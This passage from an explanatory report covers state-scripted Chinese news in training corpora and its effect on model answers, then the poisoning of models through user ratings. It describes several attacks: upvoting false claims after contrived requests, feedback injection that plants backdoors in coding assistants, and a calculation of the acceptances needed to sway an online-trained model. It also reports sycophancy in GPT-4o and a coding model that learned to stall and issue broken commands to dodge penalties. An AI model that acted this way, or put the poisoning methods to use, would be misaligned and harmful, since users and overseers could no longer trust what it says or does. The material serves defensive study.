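where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sequences in the two documents. For example, an article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 would score 120 / √360,000 = 0.2 if they had 120 in common. The researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 85.6% of them and the other in 94.8%.

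About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%.

On their project website, Waight and colleagues say the overall rate is about 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because it includes official wording found anywhere but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia itself. When the team searched for Wikipedia's wording the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, which lowers the ratio to about 12.

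This study establishes that a public corpus contains a lot of official wording, especially on politics, but it can't establish what data commercial developers use. A matching page doesn't necessarily support the government, since a critical article that quotes a party resolution at length could also match.

### What commercial models can recite

For commercial models, the team used a completion test similar to DFRLab's. They selected 1,000 20-word phrases typical of the official articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and compared each model's continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one.

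The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases. A stricter limit of 20% roughly halved the figures. The official phrases were not easier to guess, since in a sample of 9.5 million CulturaX documents only 6.5% of their openings had a single continuation, compared with 44% for the ordinary phrases.

For a harder test with longer passages, the researchers picked three consecutive sentences at random from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Given the first half of each passage, the models completed 37 different passages almost word for word. Claude Opus completed the most, with 26.

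These results are good evidence that American companies trained their models on text from Chinese state-coordinated articles. But they don't show that the models learned falsehoods from it. The recited passages include a report of a cargo spacecraft's launch and the central bank's announcement of an interest-rate cut, both ordinary news.

### Training a model on scripted news

To find out what such text does to a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in a version with 13 billion parameters. Its original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained three copies on different Chinese text:

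- scripted newspaper articles;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
- general web documents from CulturaX that had little wording in common with official articles.

The team pretrained each copy on up to 64,000 extra examples, then gave all the copies the same post-training on English instructions. They asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a copy without the extra pretraining.

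All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the training had no effect. The examples were at most 512 tokens long, so they totalled at most about 3.3 million tokens. That is within the 1 to 5 million tokens at which Slocum's models began to adopt a false claim.

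The models' answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" illustrate the difference:

| Extra training text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted articles | No, China is a socialist democracy |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system |
| General web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |

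This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training data themselves, so it is the main evidence for a causal effect. The copies began as the same model and had the same post-training, so the difference between them must come from the extra text or from chance. The comparison with other state-controlled news also makes it unlikely that Chinese text, or Chinese news in general, explains the whole effect. That comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of scripting, because the topics used for matching were as broad as "business and finance". The published margins of error cover variation between questions but not between repeated training runs.

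It is less certain that a commercial model would be affected in the same way. The scripted articles came at the end of pretraining, when text has more influence, and no other text diluted them. The model's earlier training data also contained little Chinese text that could contradict them. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and don't claim that it reproduces commercial training.

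The shift was greatest in simplified Chinese, the language of the articles. It carried over more strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, than to languages such as Russian and Spanish. Comparing a commercial model's answers in Chinese and English is therefore a way to look for the same effect. If the model was trained on the same kind of text, it should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese.

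### The same question in two languages

The researchers asked commercial models political questions in both languages. They then translated the answers so that a judge saw each pair in one language and could not tell which answer came from the Chinese question.

In a preregistered test, nine research assistants compared answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. On 70 questions about China, they judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

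A larger test used 828 questions about six countries, with models judging the answers. On China, the answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, so the gap was wider in each company's larger model. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Correcting the scores with a sample of human judgements barely changed them.

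To check whether ordinary users would encounter the difference, the team repeated the test with 822 questions about Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, about 30% of users wanted an answer to a question, and about half wanted the chatbot to write something for them, such as a school essay, so a slanted reply can reach people other than the user who asked for it.

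The questions in each pair differed only in language, so these tests establish that language changes the answer, but not what about Chinese text makes it more favourable. One possible explanation is media control, and another is that people writing in Chinese simply think better of China.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If media control is the reason, other countries should show the same pattern. The team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of a national language, such as Turkmenistan for Turkmen and Iceland for Icelandic. In such cases, the country's own media probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. English and Spanish would not suit this test because their text comes from many countries with different governments.

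The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions, about 134 per country, in the national language and in English. The questions covered each country, its institutions and its leaders. They then compared the share of answers that were more favourable in the national language with the country's score on the Reporters Without Borders World Press Freedom Index.

The less free a country's press, the more the models tended to give the favourable answer in its national language. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models tended to be somewhat more critical in the national language. The researchers suggest that competing media may create a demand for negative news.

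The team had run most of these audits on models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, a team member who has since accepted a job at Google DeepMind, reports a repeat with current models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89, which in a straight-line relationship would account for about 79% of the variation between countries (0.89² ≈ 0.79). Every current model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the official phrases. The repeat shows that the pattern wasn't limited to older models, but it is not an independent replication because it uses the team's own questions and methods.

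The evidence from the 37 countries is correlational. Countries with little press freedom also tend to be poorer and less democratic, and some of their languages have little text on the web. A model that writes a language badly might give blander answers in it, which a judge could mistake for favourable ones. The researchers checked for this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. If the languages themselves made answers more positive, answers about these two countries should have been more positive too, and for the most part they weren't. However, answers about China did tend to be somewhat more favourable in the languages of countries with an unfree press.

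### Why the usual checks let it through

A scripted newspaper article is fluent and well organised, so simple rules and quality classifiers are unlikely to reject it. It appears in an established newspaper, and links to that newspaper help crawlers find it. The 3.1 million matches in CulturaX remained after the corpus had been cleaned and deduplicated.

Deduplication does little because most of the matched documents share only some passages with an official article. Many combine text from several places. Removing long repeated passages, as Dolma 3's software does, would eliminate some of the copied text. It would leave the stock phrases that Chinese officials and journalists are expected to use, which appear in articles about quite different events.

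Blocking official sites would not help much either, since only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches contributed about 21,000 documents, less than 1% of the total, although some documents in the corpus have no usable web address. The ten include a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels, which a developer would not think to list as propaganda outlets.

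A developer could instead remove every document that matches a known official article, as Waight's team did. This would delete accurate news about rate cuts and rocket launches along with the slanted political coverage. For some leaders or institutions, it would remove almost a quarter of the Chinese documents that mention them.

A method that detects copying would give less weight to dozens of newspapers that print the same script, but it can't restore the articles that censors removed or that journalists were afraid to write.

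### Side effect or deliberate attack

Chinese officials almost certainly didn't write these scripts to influence language models. The articles date from 2012 to 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of that period. Any effect on models is a by-product of ordinary media control, whereas the Pravda network's operators may have meant to target chatbots.

Investigators can expose a covert network, governments can sanction its owner, and developers can block its sites. These measures don't work well against a country's ordinary press, which publishes openly and would produce the same text if chatbots didn't exist. A developer who looked only for signs of an attack would miss the press's influence, and would need to measure how much of the text on a subject comes from one institution, whatever its motives.

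If a government did start targeting language models, it could publish more of its usual articles in languages with little other text. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell a deliberate campaign from the normal output of state media.

### Whether a favourable answer reflects a false belief

The studies measure how positively an answer portrays a country or leader, rather than what the model takes to be true. Some questions ask for an opinion, such as the model's view of a particular leader. Others mix fact and judgement, such as whether China's parliament is a "rubber stamp". An answer can also become more favourable by leaving out a scandal, without saying anything false.

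The comparison of pairs is also limited because it records which answer is more favourable but not by how much. If every answer in Chinese were more favourable than its English counterpart by a single adjective, the score would be 100%. The pretraining experiment partly addresses this, because GPT-4o also rated each answer on its own, and scripted news again increased the share of positive answers the most.

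How favourable an answer is to the government can also be a poor guide to how accurate it is. When asked in Chinese whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on scripted articles praised them and said that the government punishes misconduct. The model trained on general web text described the electoral system as multi-party, which is a clearer factual error than most of what the first model wrote.

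The results therefore best support the claim that official text changes how models portray a government. It probably changes some factual beliefs too, since whether a country's elections are competitive is partly a question of fact. To establish that, researchers would need questions with checkable answers, such as how many people died in a disaster that a government has played down. They could ask in both languages and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the official and accurate figures. The team's small study of vaccine schedules comes closer, because schedules differ between countries and anyone can look up the right one.

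### What else could explain the pattern

National pride could make people write warmly about their own country even without censorship. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their main difficulty with the Chinese evidence is separating pride from state influence. In the pretraining experiment, general Chinese web text did make the model more favourable to the government, so some of the effect doesn't depend on scripted news. But scripted articles had a larger effect, and pride alone wouldn't explain why the preference for a country's own language is weak or absent where the press is free. Censorship also affects what ordinary people write, so the slant in general web text may partly result from state control.

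If English-language reporting on China is unusually hostile, a fair answer in Chinese would look favourable by comparison. The researchers repeated part of the 37-country study with Spanish and Chinese as the reference language instead of English. They got similar results, except for Claude Sonnet when they used Chinese, so a peculiarity of English probably doesn't explain the overall pattern. The results don't show which language gives the more accurate answer.

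Developers may use post-training to make their models handle political questions differently in different languages, which could create a gap unrelated to pretraining. Post-training can also hide the influence of pretraining. When the researchers translated their English instructions into Chinese, the effect of scripted news shrank. A developer could shrink the gap further by training the model to answer the same way in every language, or by translating each question into English before the model answers it. Waight and colleagues point out that either method might remove the visible difference without removing the institution's influence.

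Models from Chinese developers show what more direct control may look like. DeepSeek-R1 answered 99% of the team's questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did. When Messing compared nine current models, DeepSeek-R1's successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. Chinese companies have to follow Chinese rules on what their models may say, so these models' answers reflect those rules as well as the training text, and are poor evidence of what official text does by itself.

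flyingpenguin, the security blog that criticised Demos's evidence of intent, argues that the paper's criteria also fit American national narratives in English-language sources, even though the United States has a free press. Its example is the flattering account of George Washington's record on slavery. The paper's argument isn't limited to governments, so it allows for this. A study that uses English as its reference would also tend to miss a slant found throughout English text. The team asked about Washington and four later presidents, but its published figures combine the answers about him with others about the United States.

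The parallel is limited because people in a free country can publish objections to a national myth, as the blogger did, and a crawler can collect them. English training data can therefore include both the myth and the criticism, though it may include far more of the myth. Where a government censors the press, much of the criticism never reaches the web in that country's language.

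## How learning from users lets users change what a model says is true

Propaganda networks and state newspapers influence models through published text, which a developer has to collect first. People who use a chatbot can influence it more directly, because many developers train on their ratings, corrections and conversations. In experiments, a few hundred dishonest ratings changed which of two statements a small model chose, but had much less effect on the facts it stated in its own words.

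### What users send back

The simplest kind of feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) studied ChatGPT's rating buttons as they worked in May 2023. Users could also write a comment, or ask for a second answer and mark it as better, worse or about the same. Developers learn more from a correction, because the user writes what the answer should have been. Programmers give feedback on a coding assistant as they work, by accepting, rejecting or editing its suggestions. Developers can also train on whole conversations that nobody has rated.

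Companies' privacy pages set out which of this data they may train on, though not how much of it they use or how they screen it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers ChatGPT, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* covers Claude, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers Gemini. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April 2026 the company would train on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant. In mid-2026 the rules were:

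| Company | May it train on individuals' ordinary chats or coding sessions? | What a rating gives the company | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | The whole conversation, even if the user has opted out | Business and API data, by default |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the user allows it | The whole conversation | Commercial products, by default |
| Google | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on | With the setting off, the rating and up to 24 hours of earlier chats | Temporary chats |
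| GitHub | Yes, unless the user opts out | The rating, along with the suggestions the user accepted or changed | Business and Enterprise plans |

The exclusion for Anthropic's commercial products has an exception, since Anthropic may train on conversations that those customers rate.

An attacker can choose not to opt out of training, so opt-outs do not stop poisoning. They may help the attacker slightly, because they remove honest corrections from people who do opt out. Exclusions for business customers keep those customers' data out of training, but the customers may still use models trained on other users' data.

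Ratings have already changed how a commercial model handles facts. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of non-factual answers, along with other labelled comparisons, to make GPT-4 invent things less often than GPT-3.5. GitHub expects similar benefits for Copilot, whose users accepted more suggestions after the company began training on data from Microsoft employees. However, a company can't identify everyone who opens a free account as it can its own employees.

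### Fewer obstacles than on the web

When a user rates a response, the conversation goes straight to the developer, without passing through the crawlers, link rankings and filters used to select web pages for a training corpus. The user also chooses the question and everything that leads up to it, while someone who comments on a website has no control over the article above the comment.

Post-training removed most of the planted bias in Graf's larger models, but developers can't count on it to weaken the effect of user ratings, which are themselves post-training data. Old ratings may also influence several models, since Anthropic keeps rated conversations for up to five years and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three.

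The developer has some advantages with user ratings that it lacks with web data. It can see which account sent a rating and what else that account has rated, and it can hold the data back until someone has reviewed it. DFRLab could search Common Crawl for Pravda articles, but only the developer can search its users' ratings for signs of an attack.

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people it talked to on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the posts repeated what a user had told Tay to say, so the episode is weak evidence about learning. For most of today's chatbots, developers collect feedback in bulk and train on it before a later release, instead of changing the model's weights after each conversation. This gives them time to run checks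 if they choose to.

### How a rating changes the model

In a common form of preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Dishonest ratings can affect the chatbot only by changing the reward model's scores.

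Some methods train the chatbot directly on the ratings. Hillel and colleagues mainly used one called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it needs only one rated answer per question. Training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = 1 − σ( f · β · (r − z₀) ), with r = log( p_new(answer | question) / p_old(answer | question) )

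Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r measures how much more probable the answer has become since preference training began. z₀ measures how far the model's answers to that question have moved overall, so an answer has to gain more than that. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how soon further change stops having much effect.

Suppose that β is 1 and z₀ is 0. Before training, r is 0 and the loss is 1/2. If the model doubles the probability of an upvoted answer, the loss falls to 1/3, and at ten times the original probability it falls to 1/11. Doubling the probability of a downvoted answer raises the loss to 2/3. Because training lowers the loss, it makes upvoted answers more probable and downvoted answers less probable, whether or not they are true.

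A user can only rate what the model writes. If the model never states a false claim, nobody can upvote it, and if it already states the claim every time, an upvote has almost nothing left to change. *LLM Hypnosis*, which Hillel's team published in July 2025 and later revised, describes an attack that words a request so that the model gives the false claim some of the time and the true statement otherwise. The attacker then upvotes the false claim and downvotes the true one. In a check on GPT-5, requests of this kind produced the false claim in 43% of 150 attempts. A much stronger model therefore also writes sentences that an attacker would want to reward, though the check did not involve training on them.

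### Strong results in multiple choice, weak ones in open answers

Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A typical training set had 2,000 rated answers. A simulated attacker had rewarded a false claim in 200 of them, and the rest came from a public collection on other subjects. Some false claims were about an invented animal, the "wag", and others were financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500, an index of American shares.

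| False claim and type of test | Planted examples | All examples | False answers before | False answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, multiple choice | 200 | 2,000 | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack |
| Financial news, multiple choice | 200 | 2,000 | 34% | 80.7% |
| Financial news, multiple choice | 100 | 10,100 | 34% | 73% |
| Facts and news, open question | Up to 2,000 | Up to 5,000 | – | No effect |
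| Preliminary test, open question | 5,000 | 10,000 | – | 16% |

The multiple-choice questions had only two options, so a model guessing at random would choose the false one half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% could therefore mean that the model had become unsure whether wags exist, without coming to believe in them. The 65% figure is better evidence of a real preference because it came from requests closer to what an ordinary user would ask. The news results are higher still, but the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before any attack, so it started with a weak grasp of the subject.

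When the model had to write its own answer, it went back to its pre-attack answers, even after 2,000 planted examples. It began to repeat the false claims only when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, and then in just 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues expect that enough planted examples would overcome the model's earlier knowledge. But the 16% test raised both the number and the share of planted examples, so it is unclear which made the difference. This matters because an attacker with a script could submit 5,000 ratings to a popular chatbot but could not supply half of all its ratings.

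Another of their experiments helps to explain the gap. The researchers put the false answers straight into the training data, attached to ordinary questions, which an ordinary user cannot do. They again poisoned 200 of the 2,000 examples. The model then gave the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice trials and 93% of open ones, so preference training can evidently change what a model states in its own words. The need for a contrived request seems to limit an ordinary user, because the model learns to give the false answer after similar requests and only partly carries it over to a plain question.

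Corrections may be more dangerous than ratings because a user who edits an answer supplies the text, while a user who only rates answers depends on what the model writes. The study did not test training on edited answers, but if a developer did this without checking the edits, an attacker would have nearly the same setup that produced the 93% result.

The result also depends on the training method. Hillel's team repeated the attack on the invented animal with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They report that the model chose the false multiple-choice answer 11% more often than the original model did and repeated the claim in 5% of open answers. They call these effects comparable to those of KTO, but KTO increased the false choice far more, from 5% to 65%.

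Ratings can change a model's knowledge in a limited sense, by changing which of two statements it prefers when it sees both. The user-only attack did not produce a belief that held up across different kinds of question. It worked better on behaviour the model had already learned. In open tests, 60% of the programs the model wrote contained an insecure setting that the attacker had rewarded. The evidence on false facts supports concern about developers who train on unchecked feedback, but it doesn't show that a few hundred votes can rewrite what a chatbot tells people.

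The experiments also left out honest ratings on the same question. Thousands of users might downvote the false headline if its subject is popular, but an obscure subject may have no ratings except the attacker's.

### Coding assistants that learn from every keystroke

In *FDI* (feedback data injection), Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) examined the same weakness in coding assistants. They identified seven components that can learn from feedback, including the model itself, the filter that blocks unsafe suggestions and the cache that stores earlier answers for reuse. Poisoning the cache or a collection of stored examples changes what users see without changing the model's weights, much as a false web page does when a model retrieves it.

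The team demonstrated two attacks on systems they had built from published designs. One assistant added examples from past feedback to its prompt, and planted examples made it suggest dangerous commands and display spam. The other kept training its model on feedback, and a small number of planted samples gave it a backdoor that led to insecure code, advertisements and malicious software libraries. Sun and colleagues found existing defences ineffective. Some real systems discard code with syntax errors or ignore heavily edited suggestions, but an attacker can write malicious code without syntax errors and insert it with a small edit.

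An attacker who targets a model that learns from its users can pick a released product, see whether the next version has changed, and try again, whereas someone who plants code on a public website has to hope that a developer collects it. How often the attacker can try depends on the developer. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, say that most providers release a new model every few months. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains the model behind its Tab suggestions far more often, and needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

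Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the idea with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to show suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many suggestions an attacker would need to accept. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain insecure suggestion 10% of the time. Its expected reward is −0.15, so the model learns to withhold it. If malicious accounts see a share s of these suggestions and accept them all, the acceptance rate becomes 0.1(1 − s) + s, which exceeds 25% once s is more than one in six. The attacker would need well over 100,000 acceptances a day for a suggestion that appears a million times a day, but only 11 for one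 that appears 60 times a day because it concerns a little-used library. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and the calculation ignores what the model learns from similar situations.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes a similar system for Composer, Cursor's larger coding model. The system can produce an improved version of the model as often as every five hours, from billions of tokens of user interactions. The team tests each version for serious declines before releasing it. A reward built on user behaviour can easily go wrong even when users are honest. The model learned to issue a broken command on tasks it was likely to fail, because the software discarded those cases instead of penalising them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written.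 The engineers noticed the second problem because the share of replies with edits fell steeply. A change to one fact about one library would not show up in averages like this.

### A deployed model that shifted without an attacker

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

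The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI says such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because the other changes involved the model's memory of users and fresher data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, one can't attribute the whole shift to ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, says more simply that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

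OpenAI describes no attacker in the episode, and none was needed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Their ratings covered many subjects and may not have favoured any particular false claim, but together such ratings can reward agreeing with the user. This can make a model less truthful, because confirming a rumour is a way to win approval from someone who believes it. If many people share a misconception, their honest ratings could reward it just as a deliberate campaign would.

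OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence, and a test that uses the same biased signal as training will tend to approve the result. Before release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the model because the users liked it.

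The quick recovery is encouraging, because a developer can go back to an earlier version if bad feedback spoils a new one, which is much easier than removing planted text from a pretraining corpus. But OpenAI's staff and users could notice flattery in almost any conversation, whereas a false date in the history of one town would come up only when somebody asked about it.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

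Defences have to distinguish an attacker from an honest user who knows something the model and most other people don't. Both send unusual feedback on a narrow subject and contradict what the model would normally say, so almost every rule that filters out attackers also filters out some of these honest users.

Limiting how many ratings one account can contribute would make the simplest attack harder. If each account could supply five ratings on a subject, an attacker would need 40 accounts to plant the 200 examples in a typical Hillel experiment. That would hardly stop an attack, since Sun and colleagues already assume an attacker with a set of automated accounts. The limit would also restrict a specialist in a rare disease who corrects dozens of answers. Privacy rules would make the limit harder to enforce. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it, so it would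 have to count ratings before that step or replace each identity with a code that stays the same across one person's ratings.

Developers could instead act on a rating only if several unrelated users agree. Someone with many accounts can fake agreement, though coordinated accounts often leave signs, such as identical timing or wording. The methods that Dong and colleagues devised for websites might help, because accounts that repeatedly share the same unusual mistakes are probably working together. But those methods have to estimate which answers are mistakes, so if most users are wrong, an honest minority that keeps giving the same right answer will look coordinated.

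A simple majority vote is worse. Suppose 1,000 people see a wrong answer about a local election, 300 upvote it because it reads well, and 20 who live there downvote it. The error wins by 15 to one. Requiring five unrelated corrections would fix the error in this case, but not if only two people who knew the answer had asked. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that ChatGPT's buttons encourage quick, individual ratings and discourage discussion among users. The 20 residents have no way to show their evidence to the 300 people who upvoted the answer.

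Discarding contrived conversations is the defence best matched to Hillel's attack, which depends on unnatural requests. A filter could drop ratings of any answer the user had already supplied, but honest corrections often fit that description. If a user writes that the mayor resigned in May, the model repeats the correction, and the user gives it a thumbs-up, the filter would remove that exchange too, along with much fiction and role-play. A less strict version would ask the model the plain question again, without the user's framing, and have someone judge the new answer. That removes the attacker's control of the context, but it costs more and loses the information the honest user provided.

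Human review before training can catch what automatic rules miss. Google has people look at a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether answers were inaccurate and suggest better ones, which it uses to improve its models. Specially trained teams also review feedback. A reviewer would probably reject a false report of a share market crash after a quick search. A correction about a village, an obscure court case or an event in a small language takes longer to check, and a reviewer with a quota is likely to side with the first established source they find over a person with first-hand knowledge.

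Using a language model as the reviewer is cheaper, but recent work suggests it would reject many good corrections. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions and had another model insert four kinds of error into them, such as a wrong name or a reversed cause and effect. They asked models to improve the 2,000 damaged answers, with or without a simulated user's feedback. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. A small model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. Feedback from 1,000 real conversations raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89%.

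The researchers then had a strong model compare the two improved versions without seeing the feedback. In cases where the large model had fixed the error only with the user's help, the judge preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time for the inserted errors and 34% for the real conversations. The second figure is less certain, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring of real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that models are poor at recognising corrections they could not have made themselves. Their users were honest, so the study doesn't test how well a judge would catch an attacker. It does show that the corrections a model would discard are often the ones it could learn most from.

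They also found that only 47.9% of the real feedback applied to everyone who asked the same question. The rest expressed a personal wish, such as a vegan version of a recipe. A developer who sorts feedback this way could keep personal wishes out of what the model learns as fact, which would remove a lot of noise but few honest corrections. A planted claim about the world would still pass, because such a claim, if true, would apply to everyone.

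Tests before release can detect planted falsehoods without identifying the attacker. General exams are little use for this. In Hillel's experiment with directly planted answers, the model's score on a short version of MMLU fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. A developer would do better to write questions about the subjects that appear in the feedback, ask them of the old and new models in several wordings, and examine every factual answer that changed. OpenAI used to treat hallucination tests mainly as a way to follow progress. After the sycophancy episode, it promised to let hallucination and deception block a launch even when other metrics look good.

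Comparing versions this way would also flag true corrections, because those change answers too. If the developer restored the old answer whenever it was unsure, it would undo some of those corrections and leave the model wrong. Checking each change against evidence avoids this, but the developer has little time to do so when the model learns every few hours.

Developers could also stop counting ratings as votes on facts. A thumbs-down or a correction would only prompt someone to look for a source, and the model would learn from that source. One well-documented correction could then outweigh a thousand ratings, which would help an honest minority and make large numbers of accounts much less useful to an attacker. This would be expensive, especially for the subjects attackers prefer, where there may be no reliable page to consult. An eyewitness with no document to cite still could not correct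 the model.
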